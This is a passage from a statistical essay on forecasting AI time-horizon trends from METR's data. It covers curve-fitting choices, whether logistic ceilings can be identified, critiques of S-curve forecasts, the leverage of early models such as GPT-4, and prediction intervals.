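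Both have a higher R² than the real data because they contain no noise. The line misses the superexponential points by at most 0.18 doublings, or about 14%, while the six real values scatter around their line by about 0.34 doublings, or 27%. METR's data could easily contain a bend of that size without anyone being able to see it. R² is still useful for rejecting a curve that fits badly, as the straight line in minutes did.

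### Minutes or ratios

The six-point fit minimised squared errors in logarithms. Fitting the exponential curve by minimising squared errors in minutes instead would give a different doubling time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured horizon is 23 minutes below the fitted line and Opus 4.5's is 33 minutes above it, so Opus 4.5's squared error in minutes is twice Sonnet's. But Sonnet is 28% below its fitted value and Opus 4.5 is only 11% above, so in logarithms Sonnet's squared error is nine times as large. The imbalance in minutes is greater across the whole series, where a curve that put GPT-4's horizon at twice its measured value would add 12 to the sum of squared errors and the same mistake for Opus 4.5 would add 102,400.

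Fitting a curve directly to the six values in minutes gives a doubling time of about 134 days. The curve comes within eight minutes of the measured horizon for Opus 4.5, but it gives GPT-4 a horizon of two minutes, a little over half the measured value, because an error of a minute and a half adds almost nothing to the total error that the fit minimizes.

The logarithm of the horizon suits these data better than the horizon in minutes. METR's intervals extend by a factor of about two in either direction for weak and strong models alike, so errors are roughly proportional to the horizon. In a fit to minutes, the early models would hardly affect the result, so there would be little reason to include them. That fit would make sense for someone who cared only about the latest models.

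The same choice, between fitting the horizon and fitting its logarithm, can decide which curve appears to fit better. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 frontier models and reported a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They fitted the S-curve by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm. The S-curve also has three parameters, and the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

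Another result in their paper shows how much it matters what a curve is fitted to. They fitted a more elaborate exponential curve, with separate terms for a model's basic ability and its trained reasoning, and it scored 2,875, about eight times worse than METR's 340. It should have been able to match METR's score, since making the reasoning term tiny brings it arbitrarily close to a plain exponential. It did worse because they fitted it to the models' passes and failures on tasks, then scored it on horizons.

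### One stage or two

METR first estimates each model's horizon, then fits a line through the estimates. When fitting the line, it treats every horizon as exact and gives each the same weight, however wide its interval. Kwa and colleagues concede that this two-stage method loses some information and that a single combined fit could use the data better.

The simplest remedy is weighted least squares, which gives precise measurements more weight. Weighting each of the six values by the inverse square of its interval's width (in doublings) changes the doubling time by less than half a day. Kwa and colleagues also found that weighting barely changed their trend. METR's interval for the doubling time already reflects some measurement error, because METR refits the trend in each of 10,000 bootstrap rounds.

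Moss used item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian did, but added a trend that ties each AI model's ability to its release date. This joint statistical model estimates task difficulties, AI models' abilities and the trend together from the passes and failures, so an AI model has less influence on the trend if its results provide little information about its ability. If several AI models fail the same task, the fit can also treat that task as unusually hard instead of counting each failure as separate evidence of low ability.

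With a straight-line trend, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of METR's interval) of 3.7 to 5.1 months. METR's estimate of 131 days is also 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.5 to 5.3 months, so the more careful method made very little difference to the doubling time. Moss's interval is probably too narrow, because this statistical model still treats the human times as exact.

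One advantage of two-stage fitting is that METR can publish a horizon for a new AI model without changing the horizons of earlier ones. In a joint fit, each model's estimate depends partly on the other models and on the trend the analyst assumed, so an exceptional model's estimate can end up closer to the trend than its own task results alone would place it.

### Which AI models count

METR fits its trend only to AI models that set a record, which left 11 of 14 models on the new task suite. Of the six in the table, this rule excludes only Claude Opus 4, and dropping that model changes the doubling time from 152 days to 151. Splitting the six by developer changes the estimate much more. OpenAI's three models (GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5) give 148 days, and Anthropic's three give 113. This doesn't show that Anthropic was improving faster, because its three points cover only nine months, all in 2025,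 while OpenAI's begin in 2023. Following one developer may keep training methods and product lines more consistent, but it leaves very few points.

The effect of changing which models are included can also be confused with the effect of changing the measurements. When METR moved to its larger task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, but the two trends used somewhat different sets of models. Fitting the same six models with the same dates gives a doubling time of 182 days using the old suite's horizons and 152 days using the new suite's. So new measurements alone can produce most of a shift like METR's. In this comparison, the line became steeper because GPT-4's horizon went down at the early end and GPT-5's went up at the late end.

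Including older models can also change which curve seems to fit best. Moss's first analysis used only the new suite, which has no models from before 2023. Kwa replied that curved trends would probably fit the earlier data less well, and guessed that the best shapes over the whole period would be exponential or slightly faster. Moss then refitted the trends with all of METR's models. The different shapes still fitted about equally well, although the older models added a kink to the data that none of the smooth curves fitted easily.

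### Parameters and points

A straight line has two parameters, so fitting one to six points leaves four degrees of freedom for judging the fit, and each added parameter removes one. Adding a parameter can't make a least-squares fit worse, because the parameter could always be set to zero, so R² favours the more complicated curve even when the extra bend only follows noise.

Adding a squared term to the line fitted to the six points raises R² from 0.983 to 0.989. The gain is small for a third parameter, and random scatter could easily produce it. Yet two years after Opus 4.5, the curve predicts a horizon nine times as long as the line predicts.

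A fifth-degree polynomial has six parameters, so it can pass through all six points exactly, with an R² of 1. The fitted curve matches Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the correct date, but 30 days later it has dropped to six minutes. That forecast is obviously wrong, but milder overfitting can produce one that looks reasonable.

Overfitting can also happen earlier, when METR estimates the horizons. METR fits a separate slope for each AI model's success curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Barry pulled these slopes towards their average, and predictions of unseen tasks kept improving the harder he pulled, until every model had the same slope.

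Analysts can restrain a flexible curve in a similar way. Ge and colleagues tried splines with 12 coefficients on their 15 models, and discouraged large differences between neighbouring coefficients. This makes the curve less flexible than a spline with 12 unrestrained coefficients, but analysts must also choose how strongly to restrain it, and that choice affects the result.

Scoring a curve on results it wasn't fitted to is a better safeguard than R². Moss compared four trend shapes, with two to four parameters each, by estimating how well each would predict observations left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points on the new suite and about three with all of METR's models, too little to choose between the shapes. This kind of test mainly checks whether a curve can fill gaps within the period the data covers. It is much weaker evidence of how well the curve will predict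 results for AI models that don't exist yet.

### Trends without a natural unit

A trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index is also a rising straight line, but its slope is harder to interpret because analysts fit the line to the index values themselves, not their logarithms, and the index's unit is arbitrary. Ho and colleagues found a slope of 0.55 units a year. If they had picked a unit one-tenth the size, the slope would have been 5.5 and the line would have fit equally well.

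Taking logarithms wouldn't yield a meaningful doubling time, because the scale's zero is arbitrary too. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's, but adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would reduce that difference to 1%. Minutes have a true zero, and switching to hours lowers every base-2 logarithm by 5.9 without changing the doubling time.

A growth rate in index points gives a doubling time only when the points are converted into another measure. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting their scale into time horizons, 0.55 units a year means the time horizon doubles every 125 days. That is close to METR's 131 days, but Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm METR's trend.

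## Why early data do not show where growth will stop

The lines fitted so far have no ceiling. An S-shaped curve has one, and fitting software will return a number for it even when the data contain almost no information about it. A good fit doesn't make that number trustworthy, because very different parameter values might fit almost as well, in which case the ceiling is poorly identified.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine its value. It is practically identifiable if the limited, noisy data actually available determine its value precisely enough to be useful. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) points out that a parameter must be structurally identifiable to be practically identifiable. Many structurally identifiable parameters are still not practically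 identifiable.

Liu, Maini and Baker (2025), in *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination*, give an example of structural failure. A colony of cells multiplies at rate r, some of its cells die at rate δ, and K limits how crowded it can get:

C′ = r·C·(1 − C/K) − δ·C,

where C is the density of cells and C′ is its rate of change. Counting cells reveals only the net growth rate, r − δ, and the level at which the colony stops growing, K·(1 − δ/r). With r = 0.45, δ = 0.15 and K = 3,900, the colony grows at a net rate of 0.30 an hour and levels off at 2,600 cells per square millimetre. With r = 0.60, δ = 0.30 and K = 5,200, it does exactly the same. More counts wouldn't help, and somebody would have to measure the deaths separately.

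The plain logistic curve passes the structural test, because three exact values determine its three parameters. Suppose the best AI models at six-month intervals have time horizons of 1, 2 and 3.96 hours. The only logistic curve through those values has a ceiling of 100 hours. If the last value were 3.92 hours, the ceiling would be 50 hours, and if it were 4 hours, there would be no ceiling. So a 1% error in one measurement can halve the estimated ceiling or remove it, and METR's intervals are much wider than that, extending by a factor of about two in either direction.

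### Growth and damping

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this happens with S-curves in general (a sigmoid is an S-curve). They write growth as

y′ = k·H(y)·y,

where y is the quantity that grows, k is its initial growth rate and H is a damping term, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 as y approaches the ceiling L. For the logistic curve, H is 1 − y/L.

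While y is small compared with L, H is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential, so early data can give a good estimate of k. The ceiling is the value of y at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point is where the product H(y)·y is largest. Both depend on the values of H at high y, which early data do not cover.

To find the ceiling from early data, a forecaster has to estimate the early part of H and extrapolate the rest. Noise makes the first step difficult. Rearranging the equation gives H = y′/(k·y), so estimating H requires the growth rate at each moment, which comes from differences between noisy values. A real damping term would fall smoothly from 1. With k taken from the 152-day doubling time of the six-model line, METR's table instead gives estimates of H of 3.0 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, −1.1 between o3 and Claude Opus 4, 2.1 between Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, and 0.8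 between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The second step needs an assumption about the shape of H. Choosing a logistic curve means assuming that H falls in a straight line, so that any slight early decline fixes the date and height of the ceiling. But Sandberg and colleagues see no general reason for damping to be linear, and their counterexample is

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L).

This H is 1 until y reaches half the ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0, so the curve is a perfect exponential up to the halfway point. They plot it for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the four curves coincide until each reaches half its own ceiling. Even infinitely many error-free measurements from below that level could not distinguish them. If time horizons grew in this way, a perfect record up to Claude Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes would rule out ceilings below 10 hours 40 minutes, but would give no reason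 to prefer a ceiling of 11 hours to one of 11,000.

Even data that reach the inflection point may not show where growth will stop. Sandberg and colleagues also draw curves that are identical up to the inflection point at y = 0.5 but then level off at different heights, because the damping then strengthens at different rates. In their examples, the ceiling ranges from about 0.67 to 1. The rule that the ceiling is twice the value at the inflection point holds for the logistic curve and other symmetric S-curves, but not for S-curves in general.

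Early data can fail to show where growth will stop whenever the early cases differ from the later ones. The first people to buy a new product are usually enthusiasts, and their purchases may not show whether everyone else will want it. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic in a population split into groups of 10% and 90% that differed in immunity and in how long an infected person took to become infectious. Two versions with quite different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply. A logistic curve fitted on day 18 would have given the same ceiling for both. That estimate would have looked precise only because of the choice of curve, which the paper calls "spurious certainty".

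### How later data narrow the range

Evidence about a logistic curve's ceiling builds up slowly. The curve falls below the exponential it started from by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached, so at 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below the exponential, and at 10% it is 10% below. The six AI models in METR's table scatter around their fitted line by about 0.34 doublings, so the curve has to reach about a fifth of its ceiling before the shortfall is as large as the ordinary scatter of one AI model.

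Statisticians measure how much a set of observations reveals about a parameter with the Fisher information. Sharp and colleagues write it as

N · Jᵀ · O · J,

where N is the number of observations, O is the precision of each one, and J is the sensitivity of the curve to its parameters. J appears twice, so an observation's value rises with the square of the sensitivity. For the logarithm of a logistic curve whose start and initial growth rate are known, a 1% increase in the ceiling raises the predicted value by y/L percent. An observation at half the ceiling therefore carries 2,500 times as much information about the ceiling as an equally precise one at a hundredth of it.

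Early observations are even less useful for finding the ceiling when the growth rate must also be estimated from the data, because a slightly higher growth rate can offset a lower ceiling. According to an analysis by Aidan Daly and colleagues, which Sandberg and colleagues cite, early observations mainly determine an S-curve's growth rate k, while observations after the inflection point mainly determine its ceiling.

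The Fisher information measures how sharply the fit worsens very close to the best estimate. Liu and colleagues warn that it is misleading when a parameter isn't identifiable, because the fit may hardly worsen at all in one direction. They prefer the profile likelihood. An analyst fixes the ceiling at some value, refits all the other parameters, and notes how far the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to the data) falls below its highest value, then repeats this for other ceilings. The ceilings for which it falls by less than 1.92 form an approximate 95% interval.

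The table does this for logistic curves fitted to the logarithms of METR's six values. With six points and an unknown amount of noise, the log-likelihood for a given ceiling is 3·ln(S/0.47) lower than for the line without one. Here S is the smallest sum of squared residuals possible with that ceiling, and 0.47 is the sum for the line.

| Ceiling | Sum of squared residuals | R² | Fall in log-likelihood | Inflection point |
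|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.983 | 0 | None |
| 1,000 hours | 0.47 | 0.982 | 0.01 | February 2029 |
| 100 hours | 0.49 | 0.982 | 0.1 | September 2027 |
| 20 hours | 0.59 | 0.978 | 0.7 | August 2026 |
| 10 hours | 0.77 | 0.972 | 1.5 | February 2026 |
| 8 hours | 0.87 | 0.968 | 1.8 | December 2025 |

The interval runs from about eight hours to infinity. The lower end is approximate because the 1.92 threshold is rough with so few points. The data up to November 2025 could rule out a ceiling just above the best AI model then available, but not any higher one. Every curve in the table has an R² of at least 0.968, so a high R² does not show which ceiling is right.

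A higher ceiling with a later inflection point also fits early data about as well as a lower ceiling with an earlier one. Sandberg and colleagues took slightly noisy data from an S-curve and plotted the fitting error for many combinations of ceiling and inflection date, repeating the plot as they added data. At first, a vast range of combinations fitted equally well. Later, the good fits narrowed to a thin band, but the ceiling could still vary a great deal along it. A single best combination stood out only once the data covered enough of the curve.

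Sharp and colleagues say that more data, better data and outside knowledge of the parameters can all help. For time horizons, using more tasks would reduce the noise in each value, but testing a 2023 model on more tasks would not provide an observation near the ceiling. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues design, the experimenter temporarily lowers a cell colony's carrying capacity, for instance by giving it less food, and learns about the limit from how the cells respond. AI forecasters can't do an equivalent experiment because they can't rerun the history of AI with a lower ceiling.

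### Why fitted curves tend to level off now

When forecasters fit an S-curve to early data, their errors tend to follow a pattern. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic whose growth began to slow around day 20, and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until growth slowed, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the day of each forecast. The estimated ceiling tended to be about twice the current number of cases.

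These two regularities are nearly equivalent for a logistic curve, because its inflection point is at half its ceiling. A fit that puts the inflection point at the present must therefore put the ceiling at twice the present level. An inflection point well in the past would usually conflict with the data, because growth would already have slowed visibly. But noise can easily make the last few values slightly low, which resembles the start of a slowdown.

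Forecasts of peak oil have gone wrong in this way for decades. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Other forecasters have announced an imminent global peak ever since, but production has kept rising. They had plenty of data and good reason to think that oil was finite. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper on COVID-19 predicted a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections in total. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times that many cases.

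Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an estimated ceiling as a lower bound if the curve hasn't passed its inflection point. This assumes that damping grows at least in proportion to y. If most of the damping sets in at once and then hardly grows, the estimate is more like an upper bound. They also mention that Theodore Modis, a forecaster who works with S-curves, suggests fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeping the highest ceiling.

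Another rule of thumb is that forecasts become reliable once y passes a third of the ceiling. This is circular when the ceiling is estimated from the fit, because an estimate that is far too low makes the curve seem to have already passed that mark. The rule can help only if the ceiling is known independently. For example, an epidemic can't infect more people than there are, but time horizons have no known limit of that kind.

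### A ceiling fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues used a logistic curve to argue that METR's time horizons might be levelling off. They fitted the curve to 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated that the inflection point was June 6, 2025. That is eight months before the paper and about five and a half months before the last model in the data. The tendency found by Sandberg and colleagues would produce a similar estimate even if the true inflection point were still to come, so the date is weak evidence that growth had begun to slow.

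Ge and colleagues contrast their result with METR's, which they describe as an inflection point far in the future. The revised version of METR's paper claims only that the start of any logistic curve looks like an exponential and that it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether the trend will level off. A fit to logarithms gives little support for an early ceiling. In the profile table, the fit improves steadily as the ceiling rises, and the best logistic curve for those six models has no finite ceiling.

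The fit in minutes gives a different result because, as before, the early models have little effect on it. From o1-preview in September 2024 onwards, horizons rose by roughly the same number of minutes over similar periods, as in the middle of a logistic curve. On a log scale, the same stretch is only a slight bend after several years of steady doubling.

Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but other published numbers allow an estimate. On METR's original task suite, o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. A logistic curve through both points, with its inflection point on June 6, 2025, passes 110 minutes on that day and levels off at 220 minutes. The same curve implies a horizon of about 14 seconds for the original GPT-4, whereas METR measured 5.4 minutes. The curve is too low there by four and a half doublings, though by only five minutes.

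The fit's error also puts a firmer limit on the ceiling. A mean squared error of 27 over 15 AI models means a total squared error of about 411, so the curve can't have missed any single model by more than about 20 minutes. It was therefore no higher than 158 minutes when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and lower than that in June. Its ceiling had to be below 316 minutes (twice 158), or about 5 hours 15 minutes.

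Comparing this ceiling with later AI models requires converting it to METR's January 2026 suite. Switching suites raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, so a ceiling of 3 hours 40 minutes on the old tasks corresponds to between about 4 hours and 5 hours 40 minutes on the new ones.

| AI model | Suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Estimated ceiling on that suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
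| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3 h 40 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4 h to 5 h 40 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 4 h to 5 h 40 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | January 2026 | at least 16 h | Not reliable above 16 h | 4 h to 5 h 40 min |

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last AI model in the fit. Its central estimate on the original suite was already above the ceiling, but its interval was too wide to settle much. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the paper, with a central estimate at least twice the ceiling. Its interval still includes the highest version of the ceiling, and Barry's alternative analyses would lower its horizon to between five and eight hours. Mythos Preview, which Nguyen and Fithian give as the last point in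 METR's original series, had a horizon nearly three times the highest version of the ceiling. Together, these results leave little doubt that the fitted curve was wrong.

The early data don't rule out a ceiling somewhat above the levels measured so far. A logistic curve that levels off at 100 hours would be only 12% below its starting exponential when it reached 12 hours, and no measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 could detect a gap that small. A ceiling of 20 or 30 hours would be easier to detect with good data, but METR's suite had almost no tasks of that length.

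The new values do not show that the older exponential trend was right either. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes, they would have reached about 6 hours 30 minutes by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's central estimate was nearly twice that. In this case, an S-curve with a low ceiling and an exponential with the long-run doubling time both gave forecasts that were too low, and the S-curve's was worse.

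A logistic curve levels off whether it is plotted in minutes or in the logarithm of minutes, but it has an inflection point only when plotted in minutes. So a claim that AI progress passed its inflection point in June 2025 can be true only of progress measured in minutes.

### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed curve, with a reason for expecting a slowdown. They suggested that progress in base models (AI models without special training in reasoning) levelled off as scaling them up became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall capability rising. Reasoning here means training an AI model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Their equation is

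horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow a logistic curve over time, and the reasoning term is zero for AI models that don't have it. The two parts multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model to work with.

This fit put the inflection point for base capability at November 21, 2024, and for reasoning at June 6, 2026. Its squared error of 204 was lower than the error of METR's exponential, but this fit also has more parameters. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levelled off.

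Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that reasoning drove recent growth. It found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures and attributed this to reasoning models. This doesn't show when reasoning will stop improving. Reasoning models had existed for little more than a year when Ge and colleagues fitted their curve, so the ceiling of the reasoning component is even harder to identify than the ceiling of the whole series. The estimated inflection point was again close to the date of the forecast, this time four months after it.

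The paper includes a theorem about how several technologies could together produce what looks like exponential growth. It concerns the product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, more and more slowly between the first and the last, and hardly at all after that. Each component lowers the growth rate as it saturates. With three components, the relative growth rate starts near 3, drops to about 2 after the first levels off, then to 1, and then to 0.

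In this simplified version, growth can never speed up on a logarithmic axis, whereas METR's fitted doubling time is shorter for AI models released since 2024 than for the whole series. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because its reasoning term only begins to matter partway through, but then the theorem doesn't explain the recent data. The theorem shows that a series of separate breakthroughs could keep a trend going for a long time, and that the trend would end if the breakthroughs stopped. Ge and colleagues say that whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come can't be determined from their data, and they leave that question to people who know the field.

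METR's series ended in May 2026, just before the two-part curve was expected to diverge from the exponential, so the January suite does not clearly test that curve. Faisal's second-hand report of week-long horizons on METR's newer tasks is evidence against a plateau in mid-2026.

### What the critics and the authors claimed

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They judged every curve on the data they had fitted it to, did not test the assumption that base capability and reasoning multiply, and left out other sources of progress such as better training data. They wrote that continued exponential improvement was plausible and that analysis of the data alone could not rule out either that or a slowdown. Their stated aim was to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and their alternative curve does show this, because it fits the data about as well but predicts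 a very different future.

However, they claimed that the data did not support exponential growth and that the inflection point had already passed. In a footnote, they defended testing the curve on the data used to fit it by saying "our main goal is to estimate the inflection point". That is harder than forecasting the next few months, because early data can't determine where the inflection point or the ceiling lies.

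The original paper, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, offered "a competing hypothesis". The later version, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed and that the goal isn't a rigorous forecast. It also calls for stricter evaluation of AI forecasts and better academic discussion of them.

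In his 2026 essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander ranked the paper first in a list of badly timed S-curves. The runners-up were forecasts that repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power would level off, and United Nations projections that repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise. He accepts that every exponential trend must end, but objects to assuming that it will end at about the time somebody analyses it. He notes that the next AI model released after the Wharton team's analysis was already far from their curve. Sandberg and colleagues found the same tendency in their simulations.

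*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* treats the fitted curve as a prediction of the likely future, which is too harsh given the caveats that came with the curve. Alexander also chose his examples of failed forecasts because they had failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Growth did stop in his example of the airspeed record. Engineers moved from propellers to jets, and each new technology raised the limit until the record stuck at about 3,500 km/h. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out the physical limit of the last type of engine, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay to develop a faster one. Neither would have needed to fit a curve to the earlier records.

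## Anchoring on initial values and the growth of forecast error

An exponential trend has no ceiling to estimate, but one or two measurements can still largely determine the forecast. An analyst anchors a curve by forcing it through an observed value or letting that value largely fix it. The simplest way is to make the curve pass exactly through the first measurement and fit only the slope. Forecasters can also start from the latest AI model's measured horizon, as the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027* did, and apply a growth rate. Anchoring can also happen unintentionally, because even an ordinary fit has to pass close to an early point that lies far from all the others.

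### How much of the line GPT-4 decides

Leverage is the share of a change in one measured value that passes into the fitted line at the same date. For a straight line,

leverage = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²,

where n is the number of points. In the six-model fit, GPT-4 came out 690 days before the average date, so its leverage is 1/6 + 476,100/616,790, or 0.94. If METR had measured a horizon twice as long for GPT-4, the line would have risen by 0.94 doublings in March 2023. The leverages in a straight-line fit always add up to 2, one for each parameter, so the other five AI models share the remaining 1.06. Claude Opus 4.5 has 0.31 and the rest have between 0.17 and 0.22.

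A leverage of 1 would mean the line passes exactly through the point. GPT-4's leverage is so close to 1 that forcing the line through its value of 3.5 minutes changes the doubling time only from 152 days to 156.

GPT-4 also has the smallest residual of the six, at 0.11 doublings, which makes it look like the AI model that best confirms the trend. But the line had little freedom to miss it. Without GPT-4, the other five give a doubling time of 118 days, and their line runs back to a horizon of 1.1 minutes in March 2023. That is 1.7 doublings below GPT-4's measured value. (Dividing a residual by one minus the leverage gives this figure without a second fit.)

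The gap doesn't show that GPT-4's value is wrong or that growth sped up. The five later models cover only nine months, and a line through them could easily miss by 1.7 doublings when extended back almost two years from the earliest of them. The ordinary 95% interval for the doubling time is 129 to 187 days with GPT-4 and 76 to 257 days without it. GPT-4 is worth keeping because it supplies most of the evidence about the pace of growth, but any error in its horizon then goes almost directly into the estimated pace.

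METR's interval for GPT-4 runs from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Using the low end in the six-model fit gives a doubling time of 128 days, and using the high end gives 183. The interval for Opus 4.5 spans about as many doublings, but its low and high ends give 163 and 140 days, because four other models came out in the same year and limit how far Opus 4.5 can move the fitted line. GPT-4's value, which influences the fit most, is also one of the harder values to interpret, because it falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that a small gain in ability can add many minutes to a horizon.

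GPT-4's revised horizon also accounts for well over half of the drop from 182 days to 152 when these six models moved to the new suite. Changing only GPT-4's horizon back to its old value of 5.4 minutes gives 171 days.

More early measurements would reduce the leverage of each one. The January table from METR includes a second version of GPT-4, from November 2023, with a horizon of 3.6 minutes. Adding it to the six lowers the original GPT-4's leverage to 0.64. It also shortens the estimated doubling time to 138 days, because the two versions had almost the same horizon, which leaves less time for the growth that followed.

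METR's long-run trend also depends on its initial values. When METR changed task suites, its estimate of the doubling time since 2019 hardly moved, from 195.8 days to 196.5. But both fits use the same old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which set the early end of the trend line. Because METR did not re-measure the models with the most influence on the estimate, the stability of the seven-month figure is weaker evidence than it seems.

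### When it pays to force the line

A simpler case shows what anchoring does to a forecast. Suppose there are five measurements at times 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, scattered around a straight line by independent errors with standard deviation σ, and a forecaster wants the line's value at time 10. Any forecast from a least-squares line is a weighted sum of the measurements. In an ordinary fit, the weights are

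−1.4, −0.6, 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8.

The first weight is negative because a higher starting value makes the line less steep. The squares of the weights add up to 6.6, so the forecast's variance is 6.6σ² and its standard deviation is about 2.6 times that of a single measurement.

If the forecaster forces the line through the first value, the weights become

−2.33, 0.33, 0.67, 1.0 and 1.33,

and the variance rises to 8.8σ². The forced line has only one parameter left to estimate, which ought to make it more certain, but every forecast now depends heavily on the error in the first value. If that value were exact, its error would drop out and the variance would be only 3.3σ².

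The table gives the forecast variance, in units of σ², when the first value is more or less precise than the other four. The forecasts in the last column weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance.

| Standard deviation of the first value | Ordinary fit | Line forced through the first value | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact) | 4.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5σ | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| σ | 6.6 | 8.8 | 6.6 |
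| 2σ | 12.5 | 25.1 | 9.3 |

Forcing the line through the first value beats the ordinary fit only when that value's standard deviation is below about 0.6σ, and even then the weighted fit does at least as well. Forcing makes sense when the starting value is known exactly, like the opening balance of a bank account. No starting value in capability data is known that well. GPT-4's interval, measured in doublings, is wider than those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and Claude Opus 4.

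Starting from the latest value adds less variance. In the same example, a forecast that takes its slope from all five points but starts at the fifth has a variance of 7.0σ² at time 10, compared with 6.6σ² for the ordinary fit. The difference is proportionally larger for short forecasts. At time 5, the variances are 1.5σ² and 1.1σ².

These figures assume that each deviation from the line is measurement error, so the latest model's deviation doesn't help predict the next model's horizon. The latest value may also be a record partly because of luck. But if a model really is ahead of the trend, and its successors build on what made it better, the latest measurement is a better starting point than the fitted line. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, when the six-model line was at a little under 7 hours. At a doubling time of 152 days, starting from the measurement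 instead of the line makes every forecast date about four months earlier.

### How far a fitted line can miss

The general formula for the error of a regression forecast follows from writing the line around its average point:

ŷ = ȳ + b·(x* − x̄),

where x* is the date of the forecast and ŷ the predicted value. The average ȳ has variance σ²/n. The slope b is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights (x − x̄)/Σ(x − x̄)², so its variance is σ²/Σ(x − x̄)². Because the slope's weights add up to zero, the errors in ȳ and b are uncorrelated and their variances simply add:

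variance of the line at x* = σ² · (1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²).

The term in brackets is the leverage formula again, evaluated at the forecast date. In the five-point example it equals 1/5 + 64/10 = 6.6, as found above.

A newly measured AI model will have its own scatter around the line, which adds another σ². Analysts don't know σ either, so they estimate it from the residuals:

s² = (sum of squared residuals) / (n − 2).

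The 95% prediction interval is then

ŷ ± q · s · √(1 + 1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²),

where q comes from Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails that allows for the uncertainty in s. For large samples q is about 2. For six points and two parameters it is 2.78.

For the six models, s is 0.34 doublings. One year after Opus 4.5, the interval extends a factor of 2.5 above and below the line. Two years after, the line gives a forecast of 132 hours, with an interval from 43 to about 400 hours. Dropping GPT-4 raises that forecast to 426 hours and widens the interval to between 23 and 7,900 hours.

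A factor of three either way after two years is a remarkably narrow range for a forecast from six noisy values. It follows from the assumption that the true trend is a fixed straight line, to which AI models always return after a deviation. Under this assumption, a lucky research breakthrough would have no effect on models released a year later.

### When surprises last

The opposite assumption is that every surprise is permanent. A random walk with drift follows

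y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where μ, the drift, is the average growth per step, and n(t) is a random shock with variance K². Each step starts from wherever the last one ended, so the natural forecast for τ steps ahead starts from the latest value:

ŷ(t+τ) = y(t) + μ̂·τ.

The estimated drift μ̂ is the average of the last m changes. When those changes are added up, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the two ends remain:

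μ̂ = (y(t) − y(t−m)) / m.

This kind of forecast therefore extends the line from the first value through the last. The values in between help to estimate the size of the shocks, K, but do not affect the forecast.

People often make the same calculation informally. In a January 2026 note, METR (2026) mentioned that time horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its first paper, which corresponds to a doubling every three and a half months. If the first and last measurements were each wrong by a factor of 1.5, in opposite directions, the true growth could have been as low as 2.7-fold, a doubling time of about 6.4 months, or as high as 13.5-fold, a doubling time of about 2.4 months. In the same note, its author, Kwa, warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

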